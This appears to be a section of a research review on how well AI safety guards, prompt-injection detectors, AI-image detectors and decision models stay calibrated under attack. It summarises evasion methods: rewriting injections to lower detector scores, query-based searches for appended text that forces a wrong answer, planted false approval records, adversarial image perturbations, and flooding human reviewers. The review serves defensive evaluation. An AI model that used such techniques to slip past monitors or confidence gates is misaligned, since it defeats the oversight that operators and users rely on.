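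Other guards had a more dangerous pattern, missing harmful prompts far more often than they flagged harmless ones. On WildGuardMix, which contains both kinds of prompt, the first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful ones and flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% and flagged 4.4%.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the guards are worse calibrated on prompts than on responses because a jailbreak changes the prompt more than it changes the answer. A prompt padded with strange characters is unlike the guard's training data, but a harmful answer is still recognizable as harmful. They also tested whether prompt length was the cause and found that all three Llama Guards had their lowest ECE on the longest prompts. The prompt also affects how the guards classify the response. When the researchers replaced the response with a blank space, the Llama Guards gave it an average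 "safe" probability of 62–63% after a safe prompt and 16–29% after an unsafe one.

### What recalibration achieved

Temperature scaling helped little. When Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on 450 prompts without jailbreaks, the average ECE on jailbreak prompts fell only from 50.8% to 49.1%. With two possible answers, a guard's confidence in the one it picks is at least 50% at any temperature, so a guard that gets only 30% of the jailbreaks right will have an ECE of at least 20%.

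Contextual calibration did better, reducing the average to 43.9%. It gives the guard a blank input to measure its bias, then divides each probability by the corresponding one for the blank. Llama Guard 2 gives a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe. If it gives a real prompt 95% for "safe" and 5% for "unsafe", the correction raises "unsafe" to about 83%. Unlike temperature scaling, the method can therefore change the guard's answers. For Llama Guard 2, it cut ECE on jailbreak prompts from 59.6% to 35.0%, but raised it from 13.7% to 39.4% on a moderation dataset in which most prompts are safe, probably by causing false alarms.

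For responses to jailbreaks, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE over all nine guards from 20.3% to about 18%, while contextual calibration raised it to 24.6%. Liu and colleagues also fitted a temperature on 100 labelled examples from the same source as the test prompts, though defenders seldom have that many for a new jailbreak. On WildGuardMix, this temperature reduced Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the original temperature reduced it to 26.0%.

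Newer guards are better calibrated on ordinary inputs. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an ECE of 8.75% for their LLaDA-Guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard on ordinary safety benchmarks. LLaDA-Guard masks parts of the text and tests whether the label "safe" or "unsafe" makes the missing words easier to predict. *ProbGuard* (2026) measures calibration on six jailbreak attacks, but it compares the predicted risk with an estimate derived from the chatbot's output probabilities, so its ECE measures something different.

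### Prompt-injection detectors with frozen thresholds

In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document or email, hoping that a language model will follow it instead of its user's request. A detector screens the text first and outputs a probability p that it contains an attack, so its confidence that the text is harmless is 1 − p. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2.

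Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then kept it fixed while the attacks changed. The thresholds were very low, at 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and 0.021 for the smaller one. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 therefore blocks any prompt it rates as more than 0.4% likely to be an attack.

In this first test, Biswas used attacks from public datasets without adapting them to the detectors. There were 263 standalone injections, 60 scams or pieces of misinformation inserted into documents, 150 "hijacks" inserted into documents, and 396 jailbreaks. A hijack tells the model to do something that looks innocent, such as translating or encoding its answer.

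To measure how confident the misses were, Biswas defined severity:

S = average of (1 − p) over the attacks with p below the threshold.

The table shows S and two versions of ECE. The pooled version covers attacks and harmless inputs together. The attack-only version is the average of 1 − p over all attacks, whether caught or missed. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Detector | Attacks | Missed | S | Pooled ECE | Attack-only ECE |
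|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | standalone | 54.8% (48.3–60.5) | 0.999 (0.998–0.999) | 0.238 | 0.588 |
| | harmful, in documents | 65.0% (53.3–76.7) | 0.995 (0.993–0.997) | 0.188 | 0.759 |
| | hijacks, in documents | 69.3% (62.0–76.7) | 0.993 (0.992–0.995) | 0.239 | 0.850 |
| | jailbreaks | 13.6% (10.4–16.9) | 0.995 (0.993–0.997) | 0.087 | 0.169 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | standalone | 53.2% (46.8–59.3) | 0.999 (0.999–0.999) | 0.302 | 0.766 |
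| | harmful, in documents | 21.7% (11.7–33.3) | 0.998 (0.997–0.998) | 0.062 | 0.907 |
| | hijacks, in documents | 69.3% (62.0–76.7) | 0.998 (0.998–0.998) | 0.159 | 0.997 |
| | jailbreaks | 1.0% (0.3–2.0) | too few misses | 0.028 | 0.059 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | standalone | 83.7% (79.1–87.8) | 0.996 (0.995–0.996) | 0.366 | 0.927 |
| | harmful, in documents | 90.0% (81.7–96.7) | 0.996 (0.995–0.996) | 0.066 | 0.982 |
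| | hijacks, in documents | 96.7% (93.3–99.3) | 0.996 (0.996–0.997) | 0.159 | 0.995 |
| | jailbreaks | 8.3% (5.8–11.4) | 0.990 (0.988–0.992) | 0.159 | 0.364 |

Biswas's main finding is that S stays at 0.99 or above however many attacks a detector misses. But S could hardly have been much lower, because it can never fall below 1 minus the threshold, which is 0.972, 0.996 and 0.979 for the three detectors. Biswas acknowledges this lower bound and adds that the missed attacks were not borderline cases, since their average p was only about 0.001 to 0.007.

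The attack-only ECE is more informative because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 gave harmful instructions in documents an average attack probability of 9.3%, but its threshold was low enough to catch 78% of them. Its scores are far too low to read as probabilities, but they rank inputs fairly well.

Setting new thresholds would not fix these detectors on documents. At their original thresholds, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 14.5%. When Biswas reset each threshold to flag 1% of those documents, the three detectors missed 96% to 100% of the hijacks. A fourth detector, a general language model asked whether the text contained an injection, missed 80.5% of the hijacks at its original threshold. But its AUROC for separating attacks from harmless documents was 0.91, so a better threshold could have caught many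 more. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a similar problem with jailbreak detectors. Thresholds set to flag 5% of curated harmless prompts did not hold that rate on real users' prompts, and detection rates were low for several kinds of attack despite a high AUROC.

The detectors seem to react to harmful wording rather than to the presence of an inserted instruction. ProtectAI-v2 gave innocently worded hijacks an average p of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. The added length didn't cause the drop, since p was 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding around the instruction and 0.007 with the same amount of ordinary document text.

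Many of the missed injections also worked as attacks. Biswas ran the document injections on two small open language models, and 41% and 43% of them worked. For ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2, missed injections worked about as often as caught ones. Biswas points out that sending uncertain cases to a person wouldn't help much, because the detector gives these misses high confidence scores.

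### Rare misses barely move ECE

On harmful document injections, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a pooled ECE of 0.062, which many operators would accept, but an attack-only ECE of 0.907. The pooled figure is low mainly because only 60 of the 838 test inputs (7.2%) were attacks, and 7.2% of 0.907 is 0.065. With one attack per thousand inputs, the same errors would add less than 0.001 to the pooled ECE.

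Biswas proves that if a detector confidently misses m attacks among N inputs, those misses add at most m/N to the pooled ECE. As harmless traffic grows, that contribution approaches zero, while the detector's average confidence on the missed attacks stays the same.

In practice, misses can even lower ECE. Suppose a detector screens 10,000 messages, of which 20 are attacks. It passes the harmless messages with 99.9% confidence and flags all 20 attacks with 99% confidence. An attacker then finds a way to make attacks pass with 99.9% confidence:

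| Attacks missed | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence in the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 100% | 0.0010 | none |
| 10 of 20 | 99.9% | 0.00001 | 99.9% |
| 20 of 20 | 99.8% | 0.0010 | 99.9% |

At first the detector is always right but only 99.9% confident, so it is slightly underconfident. When it misses half the attacks, its accuracy falls to match its confidence, and ECE drops almost to zero. When it misses all 20 attacks, ECE returns to its original value. Martin-Maroto and colleagues designed the Calibrated Size Ratio to expose confident errors, but it would be only 2 in this case, because 99.9% confidence on 10,000 passed messages implies about 10 errors and the detector makes 20.

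ECE also gives the same weight to a false alarm and a miss made with equal confidence, though a false alarm causes a brief delay and a miss may compromise the user's data.

A detector can have a low ECE and still miss many attacks, even when attacks are common. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested fast decision models on 125 attacks and 125 harmless queries. One model, Tev1-4B, had an ECE of 0.045 but caught only 70.4% of the attacks. It raised no false alarms, so its overall accuracy was 85.2%, and confidence close to that figure is enough for a low ECE.

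### Rewriting an injection to lower its score

In one experiment, Biswas did target the detector's confidence. A language model rewrote each of 91 document injections four times as ordinary prose, and Biswas kept whichever version, including the original, the detector scored lowest. The attack requires only queries to the detector. The share of missed attacks rose from 59.3% to 98.9% for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and from 64.8% to 86.8% for ProtectAI-v2.

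The softer wording also made the instructions less effective. The originals worked on the target model 38.5% of the time, and the rewritten versions worked 15.4% or 19.8% of the time, depending on the detector. Overall, 15.4% of the injections both passed the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and worked, compared with 16.5% for ProtectAI-v2.

Biswas presents this as a way to make detectors confidently miss injections, but unaltered injections succeeded more often. In the earlier test on the same target model, 23% of them passed the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and worked, and 29% passed ProtectAI-v2 and worked. An attacker would do better by rewriting only the injections that a detector catches, or by choosing among the rewrites that still work. Biswas tested neither option and regards the results as a lower limit on what a stronger attacker could do.

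Rewriting also defeats language models used to detect fake news. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) found that style changes pushed accuracy towards or below chance in all nine combinations of model and dataset, while ECE rose sharply. As with other label-changing attacks, much of that rise probably comes from the drop in accuracy.

### AI-image detectors

An AI-image detector outputs the probability that a picture is synthetic. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained two of these detectors on photographs and images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The main detector added a simple classifier to CLIP, a general-purpose image model.

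The attack used PGD to make the detector classify fakes as real. It could change values only in a band across the top or bottom of the picture, covering 22% of the height, and each value by at most 16/255. Each step also simulated resizing, compression and screenshots, so that the perturbation would still work after the picture was posted online. The aim was to change the label, so the high confidence in wrong answers that PGD usually produces is a by-product.

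These are the CLIP detector's results with the band at the bottom, including 95% intervals where Budhkar and colleagues give them. AUC is the AUROC for telling fakes from photographs.

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.997 (0.993–1.000) | 0.938 (0.914–0.961) |
| Accuracy | 99.2% (98.3–100) | 82.0% (78.3–85.8) |
| Fakes passed as real | 1.0% (0–2.6) | 35.6% (28.9–42.2) |
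| ECE | 0.167 | 0.251 |

With the band at the top, ECE after the attack was 0.237.

Budhkar and colleagues describe the rise in ECE as a calibration collapse in which the detector becomes confidently wrong. Most of the starting ECE of 0.167 must have come from underconfidence, however, because the detector was 97% or 99.2% accurate on unattacked images in their tests, and overconfidence could therefore account for at most 0.03. After the attack, 18% of the answers were wrong, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.18 of the 0.251. The rise of 0.084 may thus greatly understate how much the attack changed confidence in wrong answers. Their plots show the scores of fakes moving strongly towards "real", but the paper doesn't report the average confidence in the fakes that passed.

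The attack in the table may also be the weaker of two the paper tests. Its results closely match those reported elsewhere in the paper for a single perturbation shared by all images, which got 34.5% of fakes past the detector, with an AUC of 0.923. With a separate perturbation for each image, 78% of fakes passed and AUC fell to 0.705. The paper reports a detector accuracy of 88.5% under that attack, which can't be right if there were equal numbers of fakes and photographs, because accuracy would then be at most 61%.

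### Certifying real images or abstaining

Other AI-image detectors did even worse under a standard attack. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 against twenty detectors, using 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated images. None kept an accuracy above 1.75%, and OmniAID, the most accurate before the attack, fell from 93.25% to zero. The attacks were designed to change the predicted label, and the paper reports no ECE for them.

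Hashmi and colleagues propose a system that never calls an image fake. It tries to reproduce the image with each known generator whose weights are public. If any generator succeeds, anyone could have made the image with it, so the system abstains and shows the copy as evidence. If they all fail, it certifies the image as real. Worse copies get higher scores, and a generator fails when its copy scores above a threshold meant to limit wrong certifications to at most 1% of that generator's images. "Calibrated" in the paper's title refers to this limit on errors, not to agreement between confidence and accuracy.

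The test was adaptive but narrow. The attacker knew the method, the generators and the thresholds, and used PGD to make a fake harder to reproduce. But the attacker computed gradients through an approximation of the reconstruction process, and the budget was again 8/255. In the main demonstration, the attacker generated 100 images from one prompt with SD3 Medium and picked the one with the highest score, 0.0148. PGD raised this to 0.0154, far below the ordinary threshold of 0.0365.

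A gain that small could mean the system is robust or the attack is weak. Raina and colleagues' text classifiers also looked robust until the attacker found a usable gradient. Another of the paper's tests gives some reason for caution, because heavy random noise, with no optimisation, raised the score of generated images to 0.0366, just above the ordinary threshold. A stricter threshold of 0.038 still stopped them. Hashmi and colleagues had set that threshold by running a PGD attack on generated images, so its 1% limit applies to that attack. They say a stronger optimiser or a different kind of attack may exceed it.

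The system also abstains on most images. Hashmi and colleagues scored 3,000 Reddit images by reconstructing them with SD3 Medium. Of these, 37.2% scored high enough for a certificate under the threshold for a 2022 generator, but at most 2.6% did under each of the thresholds for four newer configurations.

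## Decision models that read misleading web pages

A decision model picks one answer from a developer's list and gives a probability for each option, without writing any text. Software can then act on the confident answers and send the rest to a person. One example is Jev, which the start-up TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. An attacker who can add text to a page that a decision model reads can change both the answer and its probability. The perturbation is made of words instead of small changes to pixels.

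### One pass and no written reasoning

A developer sends Jev a description of a situation, a question and the permitted answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer in a single pass. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One" model. *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) traces the name to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive judgement. The company trained Jev with Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, which aims to make its probabilities match how often its answers are right.

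OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft-Decision-1 have similar interfaces. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (2026), an application can use the Microsoft model's probabilities to decide whether to act, wait or ask for a review. Microsoft advises developers to check their thresholds on examples typical of their own use.

Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* gives an example of a confidence gate. A company asks Jev whether a customer wants a refund, and its software goes ahead if the confidence is above, say, 85%. The article warns that Jev can misclassify information and is vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

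Some early tests were encouraging. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft’s Decision-1 AI Model Claims 35x Faster Speed Than GPT-6 Sol* reports that Microsoft found that varying the input in eight ways changed the model's decision only 1.3% of the time on average, though nobody had independently verified this result. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* describes an engineer's test of Jev on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections. A confidence threshold of 0.90 accepted 41.1% of the answers, all of them correct.

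### Two kinds of false comment

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests four decision models as the part of a browser agent that chooses what to click. The 1,440 artificial tasks cover six kinds of calculation, such as comparing two numbers or working out a percentage, at eight levels of difficulty. Each page shows the numbers, a third-party comment, and two to four answer buttons. The user's question reaches the model separately, so the attacker can't alter it.

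Every task has three versions that differ only in the comment on the page. In the clean version, the comment gives no answer. In one misleading version, it claims that someone has already verified a wrong answer. In the other, it gives the numbers or symbols a false meaning without mentioning the answer. Suppose the page lists A as 2 and B as 3, and the user wants to know whether A is greater than B. The first misleading comment claims that someone has verified that A is greater. The second claims that the letters stand for −2 and −3, which would make A greater.

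Neither kind contains a command, so a prompt-injection detector that looks for harmful wording might well miss both. Li and colleagues wrote one comment of each kind per task before running any model and did not adjust them afterwards. They designed the comments to steer a model toward a particular wrong button, but not to make it highly confident.

The table gives accuracy, mean confidence and ECE, in that order and in percent, with ECE computed over 15 bins:

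| Model | Clean page | False answer | False meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8 / 93.0 / 2.2 | 36.8 / 83.4 / 47.2 | 36.6 / 76.0 / 41.1 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5 / 95.4 / 1.7 | 80.5 / 86.5 / 6.9 | 27.2 / 79.9 / 52.8 |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0 / 76.6 / 3.4 | 33.8 / 79.4 / 45.7 | 45.0 / 54.8 / 11.8 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 93.6 / 90.4 / 3.3 | 43.0 / 89.3 / 46.9 | 40.3 / 79.0 / 38.6 |

Average ECE across the four models rose from 2.6% on clean pages to 36.7% with a false answer and 36.1% with a false meaning. At least one of the two comments made the model choose the button the attacker wanted on an average of 81.2% of tasks. On the misleading pages, Jev 1.13 did no better than random clicking, which would get about 36% of these tasks right.

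The two kinds of comment are most effective at different difficulty levels. For Jev 1.13, false answers raised ECE to 23.5% at the easiest level and 74.2% at the hardest, while false meanings raised it to 67.7% and 20.1%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model falling back on a supplied answer when a calculation is too hard to do in one pass, and calculating correctly but with the false numbers when it is easy.

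Weak arithmetic can't account for most of the errors, because Jev 1.13 got almost 95% of these tasks right on clean pages. Arithmetic still may not be a fair test of Jev, since Tech Trenches reports that TypeSafe lists unreliable counting and lower accuracy on questions with several steps among its weaknesses.

### Lost accuracy and lost confidence

Mean confidence fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and comment, even though ECE rose steeply. Confidence rose only for Luna Decisions with false answers, by 2.7 points.

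For Jev 1.13 with false meanings, accuracy fell 58.2 points, from 94.8% to 36.6%, while mean confidence fell only 17.0 points, from 93.0% to 76.0%. The resulting 39.4-point gap between confidence and accuracy accounts for nearly all of the 41.1% ECE. If the comments had caused the same errors but left every confidence unchanged, ECE would have been at least 56.4% (93.0 − 36.6). The drop in confidence therefore lowered ECE by at least 15 points, and the whole increase in ECE comes from lost accuracy.

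False meanings lowered Luna Decisions' accuracy by 34 points, but its ECE was only 11.8% because its confidence also fell, by 22 points. Jev 1.14 had a lower ECE with false answers, 6.9%, because it still got 80.5% of the tasks right.

### Four classes of severity

To see what happened to individual decisions, Li and colleagues took the tasks that each model got right on the clean page and sorted the results on the misleading page into four classes:

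- S1: the answer is still right, and the right button's probability has not fallen.
- S2: the answer is still right, but the right button's probability has fallen.
- S3: the answer is wrong, with confidence below 0.8.
- S4: the answer is wrong, with confidence of 0.8 or more.

A gate at 0.8 refuses the S3 errors and accepts the S4 errors. The table gives each class as a percentage of the tasks that the model first got right:

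| Model | Comment | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | false answer | 1.3 | 37.3 | 15.2 | 46.2 |
| | false meaning | 2.6 | 33.8 | 20.9 | 42.6 |
| Jev 1.14 | false answer | 12.9 | 69.5 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| | false meaning | 3.0 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 49.9 |
| Luna Decisions | false answer | 7.5 | 32.5 | 23.1 | 36.9 |
| | false meaning | 2.6 | 50.0 | 39.8 | 7.6 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | false answer | 2.4 | 43.1 | 8.2 | 46.3 |
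| | false meaning | 5.1 | 36.1 | 18.5 | 40.3 |

S4 errors outnumber S3 errors in six of the eight rows. With false meanings, Jev 1.13 got 867 of its 1,365 tasks wrong, and 582 of those errors had a confidence of at least 0.8. A gate that blocked answers with confidence below 0.8 would have stopped only a third of the new errors.

The models gave the right button a lower probability in 87% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the comment. Even when the comment didn't change a model's answer, it usually lowered the probability of the right button. This differs from a fall in confidence, because confidence refers to the wrong button once the answer changes.

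### What a higher threshold does

On clean pages, raising the threshold worked as an operator would expect. On misleading pages, it made the accepted answers worse. These are the results for Jev 1.13 on all 1,440 tasks:

| Page | Wrong without a gate | Accepted at 0.80 | Wrong among those | Accepted at 0.95 | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.2% | 1,251 | 0.7% | 1,091 | 0.2% |
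| False answer | 63.2% | 924 | 75.3% | 484 | 95.9% |
| False meaning | 63.4% | 700 | 83.7% | 350 | 90.6% |

With false answers, the gate at 0.95 accepted 464 of the 910 wrong answers but only 20 of the 530 right ones. The counts at the two thresholds imply that the AUROC of confidence was at most about 0.36 with false answers and 0.44 with false meanings. Both are below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. Li and colleagues report that the effect varied in size between models.

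A comment not designed to change confidence therefore had a similar effect to ACE, the attack that reverses the confidence ranking on purpose. The reason may be the same as for ordinary image classifiers under PGD, where a shift large enough to change most answers gives the wrong ones a wide lead and leaves the remaining right ones with a narrow lead. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

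### Instructions and brief reasoning

Li and colleagues tried two additions to the models' instructions. One told the models to ignore all outside information. It cut the share of attacks on Jev 1.13 that produced the intended wrong answer from 61.6% to 10.1%, and brought the model's ECE below 4% on both kinds of misleading page. With the same instruction, Luna Decisions still gave the intended wrong answer in 41.7% of attacks. The instruction is also useless for tasks that depend on comments, such as summarising a forum discussion.

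The other instruction told the models to weigh outside information cautiously against the original numbers. With this instruction, false answers succeeded less often against Jev 1.13 (43.8% instead of 62.4%), but false meanings succeeded more often (66.7% instead of 60.7%). Jev 1.14 and Microsoft-Decision-1 showed the same pattern. Telling a model to consider the comment may make it more likely to use the false meaning in its calculation.

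Letting a model reason in writing helped more. Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model, using 48 of the tasks. The table gives accuracy on the 96 misleading pages, with the average response time under the cautious instruction:

| Configuration | Original instruction | Cautious instruction | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 29.2% | 38.5% | 0.29 s |
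| Chat model, no reasoning | 54.2% | 68.8% | 1.19 s |
| Chat model, low reasoning effort | 83.3% | 95.8% | 1.94 s |
| Chat model, high reasoning effort | 92.7% | 99.0% | 1.87 s |

At low effort, the chat model wrote fewer than 30 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) per answer on average. The rise from 38.54% to 95.83% that Li and colleagues emphasise combines two changes. Under the cautious instruction, moving to the chat interface without reasoning added 30 points, and reasoning added another 27. The chat model at low effort is also slower than Luna Decisions. An agent that makes 50 decisions in a row would spend about 97 seconds on them with the chat model and about 14 seconds with Luna Decisions.

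The comparison measures accuracy and response time, not confidence. An operator who switches to the chat model may also lose the number the gate uses, because chat interfaces don't always return a probability for each option.

### A search for text that changes the decision

In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that a confidence gate works much better for some decision models than Li and colleagues' results suggest. They tested seven systems on 240 real records, including customer complaints, contract clauses and code. For each record, they tried to force each wrong answer separately, which gave 990 targets.

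The attacker can only add text to the end of one field. The text has up to four parts: a false sign that the original document has ended, a claim of authority, a statement of the wrong answer as fact, and an instruction to choose it. A language model writes several versions of each part for the targeted record. The attack then uses the probabilities the decision model returns to search for a combination that works. If the wrong answer's probability rounds to zero, the attack instead searches for text that lowers the leading answer's probability.

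The probabilities that let an operator set a gate thus also help the attacker. Attacks on Jev 1.13 succeeded 62% of the time when the probabilities gave a usable signal at the start, and 26% when they didn't. But the targets with a usable signal may have been easier to attack anyway, and Birur and colleagues did not run a version of the search that sees only the chosen answer.

Successful attacks took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the system. The next table counts only decisions that were right before the attack. The last column covers those that started with a confidence of at least 0.85, and gives the share that the attack turned into wrong answers with a confidence still at or above 0.85.

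| System | Attacks that forced the chosen answer | Confident decisions turned into confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 and 1.14, strands-2B, clef | 32–69% | 0.3–4.9% |
| decider-4b, Luna Decisions | 79% and 88% | about 20% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 99% | nearly 90% |

Birur and colleagues write that the threshold worked as intended on four systems and failed on two. This count omits one of the seven systems, and by their own figures the threshold gave poor protection on all three systems in the last two rows. GLiNER2.5, a small classifier that got only 65% of the records right before the attack, had a median confidence of 0.99 in its forced errors, compared with medians between 0.61 and 0.75 for the four systems where the threshold worked.

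High confidence before the attack also protected some models more than others. Attacks on Jev succeeded 62% of the time when its original answer had the smallest leads, but only 21% of the time when it had the largest. Attacks on Luna Decisions succeeded 84% to 92% of the time, whatever the lead.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested Jev 1.13 and 1.14, but they differ widely on how many errors would pass a confidence gate. Li and colleagues found that the models gave wrong answers with at least 0.8 confidence on between 8% and 50% of the tasks they had first got right. Birur and colleagues found that at most 4.9% of confident decisions became errors with at least 0.85 confidence.

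The stopping rule probably explains much of this. Birur and colleagues' search ends once the wrong answer leads by 0.2 on the logarithmic scale and a second query confirms it. With two options, a lead of 0.2 means a confidence of only 55%. Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers would behave the same way with κ set to 0.2. In its later stages, Birur and colleagues' search also deletes any text not needed to keep that lead, which could lower the confidence further. Li and colleagues' comments have no stopping rule, so some push a model far past the point where its answer changes.

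An attacker who wanted to pass the gate would keep searching for an attack that worked. Birur and colleagues did not test this, but Jev made confident errors in two of their examples. Jev 1.13 gave one forced answer a confidence of 0.92, and Jev 1.14 gave another 0.96. Their low figures for Jev are therefore better read as a minimum than as a measure of how well the gate resists attack.

The tasks also differ. A false meaning doesn't change the calculation, so the model may be as confident in the result as it would be on a clean page. When text is added to the end of a complaint, the model has to weigh it against the complaint itself. On records where the content determines the answer, such as which team should handle a complaint, attacks on Jev succeeded 3% to 9% of the time. When the task was to pick the file that a software fix had changed, attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the time on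 every system, perhaps because naming a plausible file doesn't contradict anything in the record.

The counts also differ in what they include. Birur and colleagues include every wrong answer on a record, even implausible ones, and leave out decisions that started below the threshold. Li and colleagues choose one wrong answer per task and include every task the model first got right.

Reasoning also looks less effective in Birur and colleagues' tests. They attacked the same Luna model through both interfaces and forced the answer they had chosen in 88.2% of attempts through Decisions, 76.5% through chat without reasoning, and 61.3% through chat with low reasoning effort. Low effort reduced the attacker's success to 4.2% in Li and colleagues' tests with fixed comments and a cautious instruction. An attacker who can try many texts against the reasoning model is harder to resist than one whose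 text is fixed in advance. Li and colleagues' tasks also have answers that a model can check by calculating, while many of the real records require judgement.

Reasoning made the Luna model less likely to follow planted commands but did not protect it from planted records. One fixed text that imitated a stored result from an earlier classification succeeded 36.1% of the time without reasoning and 44.8% with it. On Luna Decisions, a bare command worked in 1.2% of cases, but adding a false record of an earlier approval raised that to 68.2%. A developer who tests a decision model only with commands to ignore its instructions could therefore wrongly conclude that it is almost immune to planted text.

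### Flooding the reviewers

Attacks that fail to change an answer can still cause harm by lowering the model's confidence. In Birur and colleagues' tests, failed attacks pushed confidence below 0.85 in 66% to 91% of the confident decisions they targeted, depending on the system. The gate then sends correct answers for unnecessary human review.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 complaints a day and its gate sends 500 of them to reviewers. If someone submits another 1,000 complaints with added text that pushes 80% of them below the confidence threshold, the reviewers have 1,300 cases instead of 500. Genuine complaints wait longer, and tired reviewers may miss the few cases where the attack did change the answer. The company could raise the threshold to catch more of the confident errors, but that would make the queue even longer. Lowering it to shorten the queue would let through more of the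 answers the attack changed.
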